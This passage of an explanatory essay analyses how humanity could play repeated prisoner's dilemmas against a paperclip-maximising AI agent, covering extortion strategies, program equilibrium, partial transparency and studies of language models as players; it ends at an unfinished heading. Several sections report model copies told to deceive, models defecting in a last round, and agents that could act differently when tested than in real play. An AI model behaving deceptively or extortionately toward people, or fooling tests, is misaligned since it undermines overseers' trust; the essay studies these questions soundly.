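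3. The agent does not know the answers in advance. It runs the numbered programs while the game goes on, adding new ones and giving each a few more steps every round. When program n stops, the agent looks up what humanity did in test n.
4. The agent cooperates until it finds a wrong answer, and then defects forever.

The agent does only a limited amount of work in each round, so an ordinary computer could play this strategy. A player that passed every test could defect in the nine rounds between tests, getting 3 in each of those and at least 2 in each test round, for an average of at least 2.9. A player that fails a test averages at most 1 in the long run. Every test has a correct answer, so a best response exists.

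But no program can pass every test. Suppose one could. We could easily turn it into a new program that takes a test number and outputs 1 if the original would cooperate in that test and 0 if it would defect. This new program has some number k on the list. If it outputs 0 when given k, humanity should cooperate in test k, but the original program defects. If it outputs 1, humanity should defect, but the original program cooperates. Either way, the original program fails test k.

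Humanity could know every line of the agent's code and still be unable to run a best response. The problem disappears if the game is known to last 100 rounds. There are then only ten tests, and the agent can punish only the mistakes it discovers before the game ends. Humanity can run the same ten programs for the same number of steps beforehand and learn which answers the agent will be able to check.

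### When the problem arises

Dargaj and Simonsen found the exact condition under which such programs exist in endless two-player games scored by long-run averages. Some outcome must give the player more than its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the opponent can hold the player to if the player always makes the best reply. The payoff table for the paperclip game shows that the player's minmax payoff is 1 and its highest payoff is 3, so the condition holds.

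In matching pennies, the opponent cannot reward or punish earlier moves, because a player who can predict its coin wins the round whichever side it shows. Simulating the opponent's program one round ahead is therefore enough for a best response.

One might object that a sensible agent would have no reason to set impossible tests. Dargaj and Simonsen answer this with a version in which the tests come only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which is too rare to affect either side's long-run average payoff. The agent's strategy can then be part of a Nash equilibrium, as long as the game has some Nash equilibrium that gives humanity more than its minmax payoff. This answers only part of the objection, because no computer can play humanity's strategy in that equilibrium. Against any real program, the agent would eventually find a mistake and start defecting. If humanity then defected too, the agent's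 own average payoff would be at most 1.

In some cases no best response exists, so even an unlimited player cannot find one. In another of Dargaj and Simonsen's examples, again adapted to the paperclip game, the agent defects until humanity first cooperates. If that happens in round t, the agent afterwards defects only in rounds whose number is a multiple of t + 1. If humanity first cooperates in round 9, for example, the agent later defects only in every tenth round, and humanity can average 2.8 by defecting from then on. Waiting until round 99 raises the average to 2.98. Waiting longer always raises the average further, yet humanity averages only 1 if it waits forever. There is no best response here only because a long-run average puts no weight on the rounds spent waiting. With discounting, a best response always exists.

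### How close can a computer get?

When payoffs are long-run averages, it can be impossible to play even a nearly optimal reply. Fortnow and Whang describe an opponent that runs in polynomial time and plays in phases, each twice as long as the one before. For each numbered program, the opponent regularly checks whether humanity's move in some earlier round matches what that program would have played. If it does, the opponent defects for a whole phase.

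The opponent will repeatedly catch and punish any program humanity runs, each time for about as long as the game has already lasted. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, humanity's average therefore keeps falling back to 2 or less. A player could average 3 by always avoiding the move of the program under suspicion, but it would have to know what every program does, including which ones never finish. Fortnow and Whang prove that the gap remains even if a program's play counts only after a grace period in which it can learn about its opponent.

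Discounting makes the problem much less serious. If the discount factor is 0.9, the payoffs after round 76 are together worth less than 0.01 points at the start of the game. Humanity can search for the best way to play the first 76 rounds, play any way it likes afterwards, and finish within 0.01 points of the best possible total. At a discount factor of 0.99, it would have to plan 1,026 rounds ahead.

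A computer can therefore come arbitrarily close to the best total at any fixed discount factor below 1. Nachbar and Zame's result rules out only an exactly optimal reply, which hardly matters in practice. Fortnow and Whang's negative results extend to discounted games, but only when a single strategy must do well as the discount factor approaches 1, so searching a fixed number of rounds ahead isn't enough. Time is the more practical obstacle, because searching even 76 rounds ahead involves 2⁷⁶ sequences of moves.

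### When several programs are possible

Humanity may know that the agent's program is on a short list without knowing which one it is. Ben-Porath (1990) studied this problem for automata in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*. In general, no polynomial-time method finds a best response. But one exists if the number of possible automata is known in advance, even for a player that is also unsure which game it is in.

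The number of candidates matters because humanity has to track the state each one would be in. With tit for tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation as candidates, there are at most 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 combinations of states. Ten automata with ten states each could produce ten billion. Planning is therefore manageable with a few precise hypotheses about the agent, but can quickly become impractical as more are added.

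### Playing against a program that learns

A known program can be predictable even if it adapts to its opponent. Hedge, one of the best-known no-regret algorithms, keeps a running total of what each of its moves would have lost so far and makes the moves with lower totals more likely. *The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (Guo and Mu, 2023) works out how to play against it in two-move zero-sum games.

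In one of their examples, Hedge chooses between U and D and its opponent between L and R. The opponent's payoffs are:

| | Opponent plays L | Opponent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedge plays U** | 1 | 0 |
| **Hedge plays D** | −1 | 3 |

With ideal play on both sides, the opponent would average 0.6 per round. But an opponent that knows it faces Hedge can calculate the exact probability of each of Hedge's moves. That probability depends on a single number, which falls by 2 when the opponent plays L and rises by 3 when it plays R. The higher the number, the more likely Hedge is to play U.

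Suppose the game lasts 700 rounds and the opponent always picks the move with the higher expected payoff in the current round. It plays R when the number is below about 15.6 and L otherwise. The number soon settles into a cycle of 14, 17, 15, 18 and 16, and the opponent averages 0.642. It plays L in 60% of rounds and R in 40%, the same proportions as in ideal play, but it gains by playing each move at the right time.

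The opponent can do even better by considering how its moves will affect Hedge later. There are 2⁷⁰⁰ possible sequences of moves, but the order of the moves doesn't affect the number that Hedge has reached, so that number has only t possible values in round t. Dynamic programming can therefore find the best sequence in about 245,000 steps. Guo and Mu proved that in games like this one, the best sequence repeats with the same period as the simpler strategy until a relatively short stretch at the end.

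Hedge would be an easier opponent in the paperclip game. Like any no-regret algorithm, it would learn to defect, and humanity's moves can't influence how quickly, so humanity's best response is to defect from the start. With a learning rate that Guo and Mu describe as common, Hedge would cooperate about three times in 100 rounds on average.

### Planning against a neural network

Someone with a neural network's weights and the software to run it can enter any record of play and get the probability that the network will cooperate next. But each run covers only one history, and evaluating a plan requires the probabilities for every history it might lead to. If the network chooses its moves at random, there are 4⁹⁹ possible histories before round 100, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹.

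The amount of work depends on how much of the record the network receives. If the software shows it only the last five rounds and not the round number, there are 1,365 possible records, including the shorter ones at the start of the game. Humanity could run the network once on each and use dynamic programming to find an exact best response. If the software shows the last 20 rounds, there are about 1.5 trillion possible records.

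Private notes that the network carries from one round to the next would make planning harder, because humanity would know how the network uses its notes but not what they contain. Fortnow and Whang describe a matching pennies automaton whose next state depends on hidden coin flips. A player who shows tails k times and then switches permanently to heads can expect an average payoff of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so switching later is always better. But a player who never switches averages −1, so there is no best response. Automata that randomise only their visible moves don't cause this problem, because the other player can always work out which state they are in.

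Humanity could also try a few dozen simple strategies on a copy of the network, playing many games with each, and use whichever did best. This would show whether the network forgives a defection and whether it defects near the end. But both these trials and reading the weights might miss a password that makes the network cooperate. The hardness results of Chen and colleagues concern the worst possible programs, and a network trained in the ordinary way probably doesn't contain a difficult logic puzzle. Simple strategies may therefore come close to the best possible total against most networks, but humanity would have no proof that a much better strategy didn't exist.

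## What changes when the opponent expects to be read, or can read you?

Planning against a known program is safe only if nobody chose the program with the planner in mind. If the agent knows that humanity will read its program and play the best reply, it can look for the program whose best reply produces the most paperclips. This makes the agent the leader in a Stackelberg game and humanity the follower. For example, the agent could submit the 248-point schedule from the section on commitment, with the roles reversed. Humanity would then cooperate through 50 defections in a row and finish with 101 points. The program would be useless against a player who couldn't read it, since nobody would keep cooperating through 50 defections without knowing what came next.

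### Extortion

Some programs get a similar result without a schedule, and even from a player who never looks at the code. The computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson discovered them while studying long games in which each side's average score settles down. As Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved, the agent can force the relation

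agent's average − P = χ × (humanity's average − P)

whatever humanity does. The number χ is the extortion factor, and it can be anything from 1 upward. If χ is 3, the agent gains three times as much as humanity from any improvement on mutual defection.

The agent's program only has to remember the previous round. Let A and H be what the agent and humanity scored in it. The program sets its probability of cooperating so that

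(probability of cooperating now) − (agent's last move) = φ[(A − P) − χ(H − P)].

The agent's last move counts as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected, and φ is a positive number small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1. With the paperclip payoffs and a χ of 3, φ can be as large as 1/7, which gives this program:

| Previous round | A − 1 | H − 1 | (A − 1) − 3(H − 1) | Agent's probability of cooperating now |
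|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 − 2/7 = 5/7 |
| Only the agent cooperated | −1 | 2 | −7 | 1 − 7/7 = 0 |
| Only humanity cooperated | 2 | −1 | 5 | 0 + 5/7 = 5/7 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is a stingy version of tit for tat. It always defects after the opponent defects, but it cooperates only five times in seven after the opponent cooperates.

The left side of the equation is the expected change in the agent's cooperation from one round to the next. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling. The right side must therefore average zero too, which gives the relation between the two scores. Press and Dyson's own proof makes a certain determinant equal to zero, so game theorists call these programs zero-determinant strategies. The argument holds however humanity chooses its moves, so being clever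 or remembering a thousand rounds doesn't help.

We can check this with the paperclip payoffs, which give a player one point each time it defects and two points each time the other side cooperates. If humanity cooperates in a share c of the rounds, the agent cooperates in 5c/7 of them. Humanity then averages (1 − c) + 10c/7, or 1 + 3c/7, points per round, and the agent averages 1 + 9c/7. Humanity does best by always cooperating, which earns it about 1.43 points per round and the agent about 2.29. Each time humanity cooperates, it gains 3/7 of a point on average and the agent gains 9/7, so humanity can't raise its own score without raising the agent's by three times as much. In the 100-round game, humanity's best reply is to cooperate through round 99 and then defect. If the agent opens with a 5/7 chance of cooperating, this earns humanity about 144 points and the agent about 227.

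Press and Dyson used the more common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With an extortion factor of 3, the extorter can average 3.73 and its opponent 1.91, whereas mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. They simulated an opponent that had no information about the extorter and adjusted its own probabilities in small steps whenever this raised its score. With a factor of 5, this opponent ended up cooperating fully in every run.

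As the agent gets greedier (as χ grows), its best average in the paperclip game rises toward a limit of 2.5 and humanity's falls toward 1, at which point humanity has no reason to cooperate. That limit of 2.5 is also the most humanity could get from an announced demand when it was the leader.

The agent could even stop humanity's moves from affecting humanity's own average score. The noisy copying program from the previous section does this if it copies humanity's last move exactly 75% of the time. Humanity then averages 1.5 whatever mix of cooperation and defection it plays, so reading the program's full code would not help humanity do better.

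In the online discussion *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), Press suggested a friendlier use for such programs. Each side could hold the other's average score at the level of mutual cooperation, and lower it for a while if the other broke the agreement. Neither could gain by cheating, because neither would control its own score.

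### Refusing the offer

Humanity can refuse to be extorted by defecting in every round. It then scores about 0.43 points less per round than if it gave in, while the agent scores about 1.29 less. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

Refusing extortion works only if the agent can still respond to the refusal. If the agent has fixed its program for good, or "gone to lunch" as Press and Dyson put it, refusing only loses humanity points. But if the agent believes, before it chooses its program, that humanity will defect against any program offering less than an even share, extortion gains it nothing and it does best to offer an even share.

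A player who always chooses the best reply can't make this threat believable, because once humanity has read the extortionate program, it does better by giving in (1.43) than by refusing (1). Humanity would have to commit to refusing before the agent commits to extortion, so being first may matter more than being well informed.

Tit for tat refuses extortion automatically because it copies each unprovoked defection. Against the extorter in the table, this leads both players to defect for good within about ten rounds on average. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that a player who understood the ultimatum would respond the same way, and that tit for tat returns to cooperation if the extorter becomes fairer. He thinks reports of extortion defeating tit for tat were greatly exaggerated. In a tournament he describes, a program with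 an extortion factor of 2 outscored its opponents in more matches than any other program except permanent defection, but came second to last in total points. Extorters also do badly against each other because, as the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak noted in the online discussion, neither side can gain anything if each insists on gaining twice as much as the other.

People seem to give in to extortion more readily when they know they are playing a machine. In the experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), people played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and people knew their opponent was a computer, the extortionate program earned more than a generous one, and more than half of the extorters averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. Perhaps people saw no point in punishing a program that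 couldn't change its strategy. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) finds that "unbending" strategies, which hold out against extortion, can lead to fairness and cooperation.

### When each program can read the other

If the agent can also read humanity's program, neither side has to be the follower. Suppose both sides submit their programs at the same time, and each program receives the other's text before making a move. A program can then reward or punish the other side for its code before the first round.

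A program can choose its move by running the other program and copying what it does. If both programs do this, humanity's program runs the agent's, which runs humanity's, and so on forever. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed one remedy, in which each program cooperates at random in, say, 1% of cases without running anything. The chain of simulations then ends after about 100 levels on average, and each program copies the cooperation of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes this kind of simulation as the robust route to cooperation between programs. A player that always defects would average only 1.02 against such a program, since it would exploit the program 1% of the time and get mutual defection otherwise.

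The simplest way to avoid the regress is to compare texts without running anything. A program can contain a copy of its own text, so it can cooperate if the other program's text is identical and defect if it isn't. If both sides submit this program, both get 2 in a single round. A side that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither side gains by submitting a different program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for such a pair in 2004.

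In the 100-round game, two identical programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in round 100. A program written to defect in the last round has different code, so the other program can punish it from round 1.

A different variable name or an extra space is enough to destroy this kind of cooperation. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, reports that two researchers each proposed the exact-copy program in the 1980s, long before Tennenholtz. One wrote it in BASIC and the other in the notation of recursion theory, so the programs would have defected against each other.

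### Must identical reasoners choose alike?

The exact-copy program resembles an argument for cooperation that the game theorist Anatol Rapoport made in the 1960s about players who can't read each other. LaVictoire and colleagues quote a later version by J. V. Howard. The argument assumes that both players are fully rational and in the same situation, so whatever one decides, the other will decide too, just as two good students will get the same answer to the same sum. The only possible results are therefore mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and since both players prefer the first, both should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality". Some of Yudkowsky's readers applied the same argument to the 100-round game.

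The argument has some force even if the players aren't perfect copies. Suppose humanity believes that, whichever move it makes, the agent will make the same one with probability m. In a single round, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m), so humanity should cooperate if m is above 3/4.

Decision theorists disagree about whether this is the right calculation. Humanity's choice doesn't cause the agent's, and defecting earns humanity one point more whatever the agent has decided. A defender of the calculation can answer that the agent is going through the same thoughts, so if humanity talks itself into defecting at the last moment, the agent will too. That answer seems hard to reject when the players are two copies of one deterministic program with the same input, because they cannot make different moves.

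But the agent in the paperclip game isn't a copy of humanity. Binmore objected in 1987 that a rational player must be able to consider opponents who reason differently from itself, and to exploit them if they play badly. An agent could excel at getting paperclips by predicting when others will cooperate and then defecting. The comparison with two students also assumes too much. The students agree because their sum has one correct answer, but the argument is supposed to establish what the correct answer to the prisoner's dilemma is.

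Humanity and the agent might only need to share a method of reasoning. They face the same table of numbers, and a shared method could treat lives and paperclips as interchangeable labels. But whether they share a method depends on how the agent was built, and knowing that it wants paperclips is not evidence that they do. Humanity would have better evidence if it could read the agent's program and check whether the agent's move depends on humanity's.

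### Cooperation by proof

LaVictoire and colleagues describe a program that does this kind of checking. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, the program never cooperates with a defector, so nobody can exploit it.

The outcome is less obvious when two of these programs meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove that the first will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 settles the question. The theorem is that if a standard system of arithmetic can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X.

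Let H be the statement that humanity's program cooperates, and A the statement that the agent's program cooperates.

1. If A is provable, humanity's program will find the proof and cooperate, so H is true. Anyone can see this by reading the code, and the proof system can prove it.
2. In the same way, if H is provable, A is true.
3. If the combined statement "H and A" is provable, each half is provable separately. By steps 1 and 2, both halves are then true.
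4. The system can therefore prove "if 'H and A' is provable, then H and A are true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "H and A". Both programs find the proofs they need, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. Assume the system can prove that if a statement X is provable, then X is true. For any X, we can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then X is true". Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof. Combining L with the fact that L is provable gives a proof of X, so by the assumption X is true. The system has now shown that if L is provable, then X is true, which is what L says. This proves L, so L is provable, and X follows.

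Real programs can't search for proofs forever. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the two programs still cooperate if each considers all proofs up to a large enough maximum length. The pair is a program equilibrium because each side gets 2 and could get 3 only by exploiting the other program, which can't be exploited.

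The two programs don't need to have the same text or even use the same programming language. LaVictoire and colleagues show that the programs can sometimes use different proof systems too. Humanity and the agent could therefore write their programs separately and still cooperate, as long as both arrived at the same general idea.

A more trusting program cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Surprisingly, two of these programs defect against each other. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the cautious program's rule gives the trusting program's rule, so the same swap turns the proof that two cautious programs cooperate into a proof that two trusting programs defect.

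Duclaux and colleagues used the same symmetry to settle the open question of what happens when the cautious program meets the trusting one. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since the cautious program never cooperates with a defector, it must defect while the trusting program cooperates.

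The cautious program also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could have defected and got 3. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore propose a variant that cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program defects against permanent defectors. This variant cooperates with copies of itself and defects against unconditional cooperators.

These results show that separately written programs can cooperate, but they do little to show that this is practical. LaVictoire and colleagues call the setup artificial because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and may need impossibly long calculations. Duclaux and colleagues had to prove what their programs would do rather than run them, because the searches would take too long.

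### Which program should each side submit?

Letting the players read each other's programs doesn't remove the other equilibria. If the agent submits a program that always defects without reading anything, humanity can do no better than to submit one that always defects too. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any equilibrium of the original game is also a program equilibrium, provided nobody randomises in it.

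Unequal bargains remain stable too. In the 100-round game, both sides could submit the same program. It would follow the earlier bargain, in which only the agent defects in every third round, if the other side's program were identical, and would always defect otherwise. Humanity would get 134 points, compared with at most 100 if it submitted anything else. Each side may know the other's program perfectly when play begins, but it has to guess what the other will submit when it chooses its own.

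Duclaux and colleagues explored this problem with a library of eight programs, where mutual cooperation is worth 2 and mutual defection 0. They found three groups of equilibria. In the first, the players always cooperate, and in the second, they always defect. In the third, both players choose at random among three programs, cooperate 11 times out of 18 and earn an average payoff of 1.5. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, the players choose the cautious proof-seeking program with a probability of at least 1/9.

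They also simulated large populations in which programs that scored well became more common. With the original library, every population ended up cooperating fully. With a slightly larger library, 97.5% did. This suggests that readable code can help a population reach cooperation if the right programs are available from the start. We can't predict from this what one unfamiliar agent will submit in a single game.

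In 2013, an open tournament tested the idea with 21 programs. Each program played one round against every other, after receiving its opponent's source code. The top three ignored the code and chose their moves at random, with the winner biased toward defection. In Glass's view, the attempts to analyse other programs had failed completely.

Luck had a lot to do with that result, though. When someone ran the same programs against each other another 100 times, the three random players came third, sixth and seventh on average. The new leader defected against nearly every program, but only after waiting for nine of the ten seconds it was allowed, so programs that tried to simulate it were liable to run out of time. The program in second place was designed to mimic its opponents but had defected every time in the original tournament. Cooperation by code reading still did poorly, but the entrants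 were amateurs, and many submitted very simple programs. A sophisticated program gains little from looking for other cooperators when there are very few of them.

Language models can read code much better than those programs could. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* by asking models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

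Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 write Python programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. In each stage, both sides submitted a program, and the two programs played ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A program could read its current opponent's code while playing. Before writing its next program, the model could also look at the opponent's last one and the results so far. They told some copies of the model to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran each match ten times.

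The programs used their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. They also became simpler and closer to tit for tat. The model still read its opponents' programs between stages, but the programs it then wrote relied on the history of play. Another language model, used as a judge, classified only about 10% of the programs from the second stage onward as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. That figure also includes a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid.

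The copies instructed to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only a moderate amount to the others. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs to simulate an evolving population, it could end up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on where it started. These results come from a single model and a handful of instructions, but they fit the theory in one respect, which is that readable programs made cooperation a stable outcome but not the only one.

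### When each side sees only part of the other

Players will usually know something about each other's programs without having the full text. Humanity might be able to ask the agent questions, or might know only which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a signal that depends on the other program but may not identify it. The signal is a list of programs with a probability for each. With full transparency, the list contains only the actual program. With no transparency, the list is the same whatever program the other side submits.

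Their main theorem concerns changes that the other side can't see. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, for any program it might submit and any signal that program might receive, it could swap in another program that looks the same to the other side and makes whatever move the player wants. If both players can do this, the outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are exactly the equilibria of the original game without randomisation. The proof takes only a few steps:

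1. Suppose that two programs are in equilibrium, and that the agent's program makes the move a. Let x be humanity's best move against a in the original game.
2. Humanity can swap in a program that plays x and looks the same to the agent.
3. The agent's program receives the same signal as before, so it still plays a. Humanity now gets its best possible payoff against a.
4. The original pair was an equilibrium, so the swap can't have gained humanity anything. Humanity's original move must already have been a best reply to a.
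5. The same argument applies to the agent, so each side's move is a best reply to the other's. The two moves are therefore an equilibrium of the original game.
6. In the other direction, any equilibrium of the original game is also the outcome of two programs that ignore their signals and simply make those moves.

In a single prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium outcome is mutual defection. The theorem also covers the 100-round game if we treat a complete strategy as a single move. Every equilibrium of that game leads to mutual defection in all 100 rounds, so partial reading doesn't help the players if both can hide what matters.

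In a single round, cooperation fails if even one side can change its move without the other noticing. If humanity can do this, steps 1 to 4 imply that humanity defects. The agent then does better to defect too, even if humanity can read its entire program.

This matters for language models because a model's moves depend on its instructions as well as its weights. Suppose humanity can inspect the weights but not the instructions, and an operator can get any move out of the model by changing the instructions. The operator can then deviate undetectably, so knowing the weights exactly doesn't make the model's cooperation any more credible. Duclaux and colleagues make a similar point about testing a program from outside. If the other side sees only how the program behaves on certain test inputs, its owner can change what it does on all the others. Tests can therefore deter betrayal only if the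 program can't distinguish them from the real game.

Signals that reveal only some behaviour can still support cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, and repeated their simulations with the eight programs at different levels. Each program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing a program it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 80%, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When the required probability was 50%, 14% transparency was enough, but programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact figures depend on the eight programs and on how the signals measure similarity between them, so they should not be applied to real agents.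 The sudden jump is more interesting because it means a small loss of transparency could end cooperation entirely.

Glass's experiment replaces source code with a plain description of a strategy. In the open-strategy dictator game, one player has an endowment and either shares it equally or takes it all, after reading the other player's description. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both descriptions and decides what the first player's strategy implies. Every strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself. Two players who take turns in the two roles are in a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of about 7.5 for defecting against a cooperator (T), 6.9 for mutual cooperation (R), 4.1 for mutual defection (P) and 3.4 for cooperating against a defector (S). The gain from defecting is therefore small compared with what a player loses when cooperation breaks down.

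The winning strategy of the nine shared if and only if the other strategy would share with it. Eight of the nine strategies, including itself, shared with it. A strategy that always took came last because only the unconditional sharer shared with it. The unconditional sharer came second to last, and only five of the nine shared with it. One of the four that refused to do so punished any strategy that shared with takers.

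When the winning strategy plays against itself, it runs into the same circularity as the proof-seeking programs. "Share if they would share" is consistent with both players sharing and with both players taking, and Glass notes that no finite amount of reasoning about what the other would do can decide between these outcomes. Here no theorem settled the question, so the result depended on the language model acting as judge. It decided that the two should share, and another judge might not have.

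Players in the game also always do what their descriptions say, because the judge applies the descriptions directly. A real agent could publish the winning strategy but run a program that always takes. If others could see only the description, they could not detect the deviation.

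## How do present AI agents behave as opponents in repeated games?

An agent's description of itself may not match its play, so it would help humanity to look at how similar agents have played. The odds in the earlier table of types, 85% for the strict reasoner and 5% for each of the three cooperative types, were invented. Researchers have run language models through thousands of repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that reciprocators are much more common than those odds imply. The same model can also look like different types in different experiments.

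### Which types turn up

The broadest comparison is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, from April 2026, which covers 25 models from seven developers. Its standard prisoner's dilemma lasts ten rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt includes the number of rounds, the fact that the other player stays the same, and the full record of play, with random letters standing for the two moves. Sixteen models, mostly small ones, played against one another and against fixed programs. The other nine, which are among the developers' most capable, played only against fixed programs. The prisoner's dilemma used 13 fixed programs, including tit for tat, grim trigger and permanent defection.

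Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's type shows more clearly in how it responded to the other player's last move and in what it did at the end:

| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection | Cooperated in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
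| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

These three look roughly like the copier, the late defector and the strict reasoner. Claude may have played the same way at the end as before, with its 56.9% reflecting the many opponents that were programs that defect. If about 60% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9, its usual responses would produce almost exactly this figure.

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did not match any of the listed human strategies. It cooperated in 14.3% of rounds after its opponent cooperated and in 22.2% of rounds after its opponent defected.

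The study calls Gemini 3 Pro and two related models "grudge-holders" and likens them to grim trigger, because they almost never cooperated straight after a defection. This is weak evidence of grim trigger, since tit for tat never cooperates straight after a defection either. An older result for OpenAI's GPT-4 is more relevant, because the model switched to permanent defection after a single bad experience, even if the other player cooperated from then on, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

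The overall cooperation rates are also hard to compare, because the models didn't all face the same opponents. The small models played GPT-5 Nano and other frequent defectors, and a model that reciprocates soon defects against them too. This may explain part of the gap between Anthropic's small Haiku models, at 39 to 40%, and its larger ones, at 69 to 72%. The most capable models also played each program only once per game.

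Even so, the study places nine models in the two groups that reciprocate and only three in the group that always defects. Humanity should open with cooperation in the 100-round game if there is at least a 1% chance that the AI plays tit for tat, so it needs only a very rough estimate of that chance.

Knowing which company developed a model is only limited help in predicting how much it will cooperate. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 had a rate of 48.4%, so the fall may have more to do with size than with a change in the company's methods. Either way, a model's record is poor evidence of how its successor will behave.

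### What they do in the last round

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, looked more closely at the end of the game. Their models chose between investing in a green project and a blue one, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. The game had a known length of 20 rounds, and one model wrote after round 1 that 19 remained. The instructions described the other player as a participant from an online pool, but it was a script, either generous or extortionate in the sense of Press and Dyson. The researchers also gave each script a good, bad or unknown reputation, and showed the model a picture of a face reacting to each result.

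With the generous scripts, the three newer models ended the game very differently:

| Player | Cooperated in round 20 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 of 90 games |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 of 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 90 |
| People, in an earlier experiment with the same design | 171 of 329 |

Little in the earlier rounds would have warned an opponent that GPT-5.2 would defect in the last one. Over all 20 rounds, the three models cooperated at nearly the same rate, between 52% and 57%. Together they cooperated 91% of the time with generous scripts and 18% with extortionate ones. De Melo and colleagues found that unconditional cooperation was the simple rule that best described GPT-5.2's play in five of the nine generous conditions, although it defected in the last round of every one of those games. GPT-5.2 often predicted that its opponent was likely to cooperate in that round, so it wasn't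 defecting to protect itself against a defection.

Gemini 3 Flash was swayed by its opponent's reputation even after nineteen rounds of generous play. In the last round, it cooperated with the generous script in 26 of 30 games if the script had been given a good reputation before the game, but in only 9 of 30 if the reputation was bad.

Someone who can look inside a model might detect earlier that it will defect late in the game. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) uses an open-weight model, whose internals anyone can inspect, in games of 30 rounds. The model sees the ten most recent rounds and is told only that the game will probably continue. After each sentence of its reasoning, the researchers measure how likely it is to defect and how strongly it believes it faces an unconditional cooperator. In a game with an announced last round, the same method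 could show whether a model was already planning to defect.

Sustained cooperation contradicts backward induction only if the players know when the game must end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven models from five developers play 15 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models could exchange promises, and they cooperated 94.5% of the time in the first two rounds and 89.5% in the last five. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the prompt gave only the number of the current round. Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected the paper's first version, which had described a known maximum length and treated the cooperation as a departure from backward induction.

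The audit also revealed an example of Dagon's second doubt, about implementation. The researchers had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, often used all 1,024 on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection. This accounted for 1,498 of its 1,920 moves. To an opponent, these moves would have looked like deliberate defections, whatever Kimi K2 was going to answer.

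### Does a model have a stable type?

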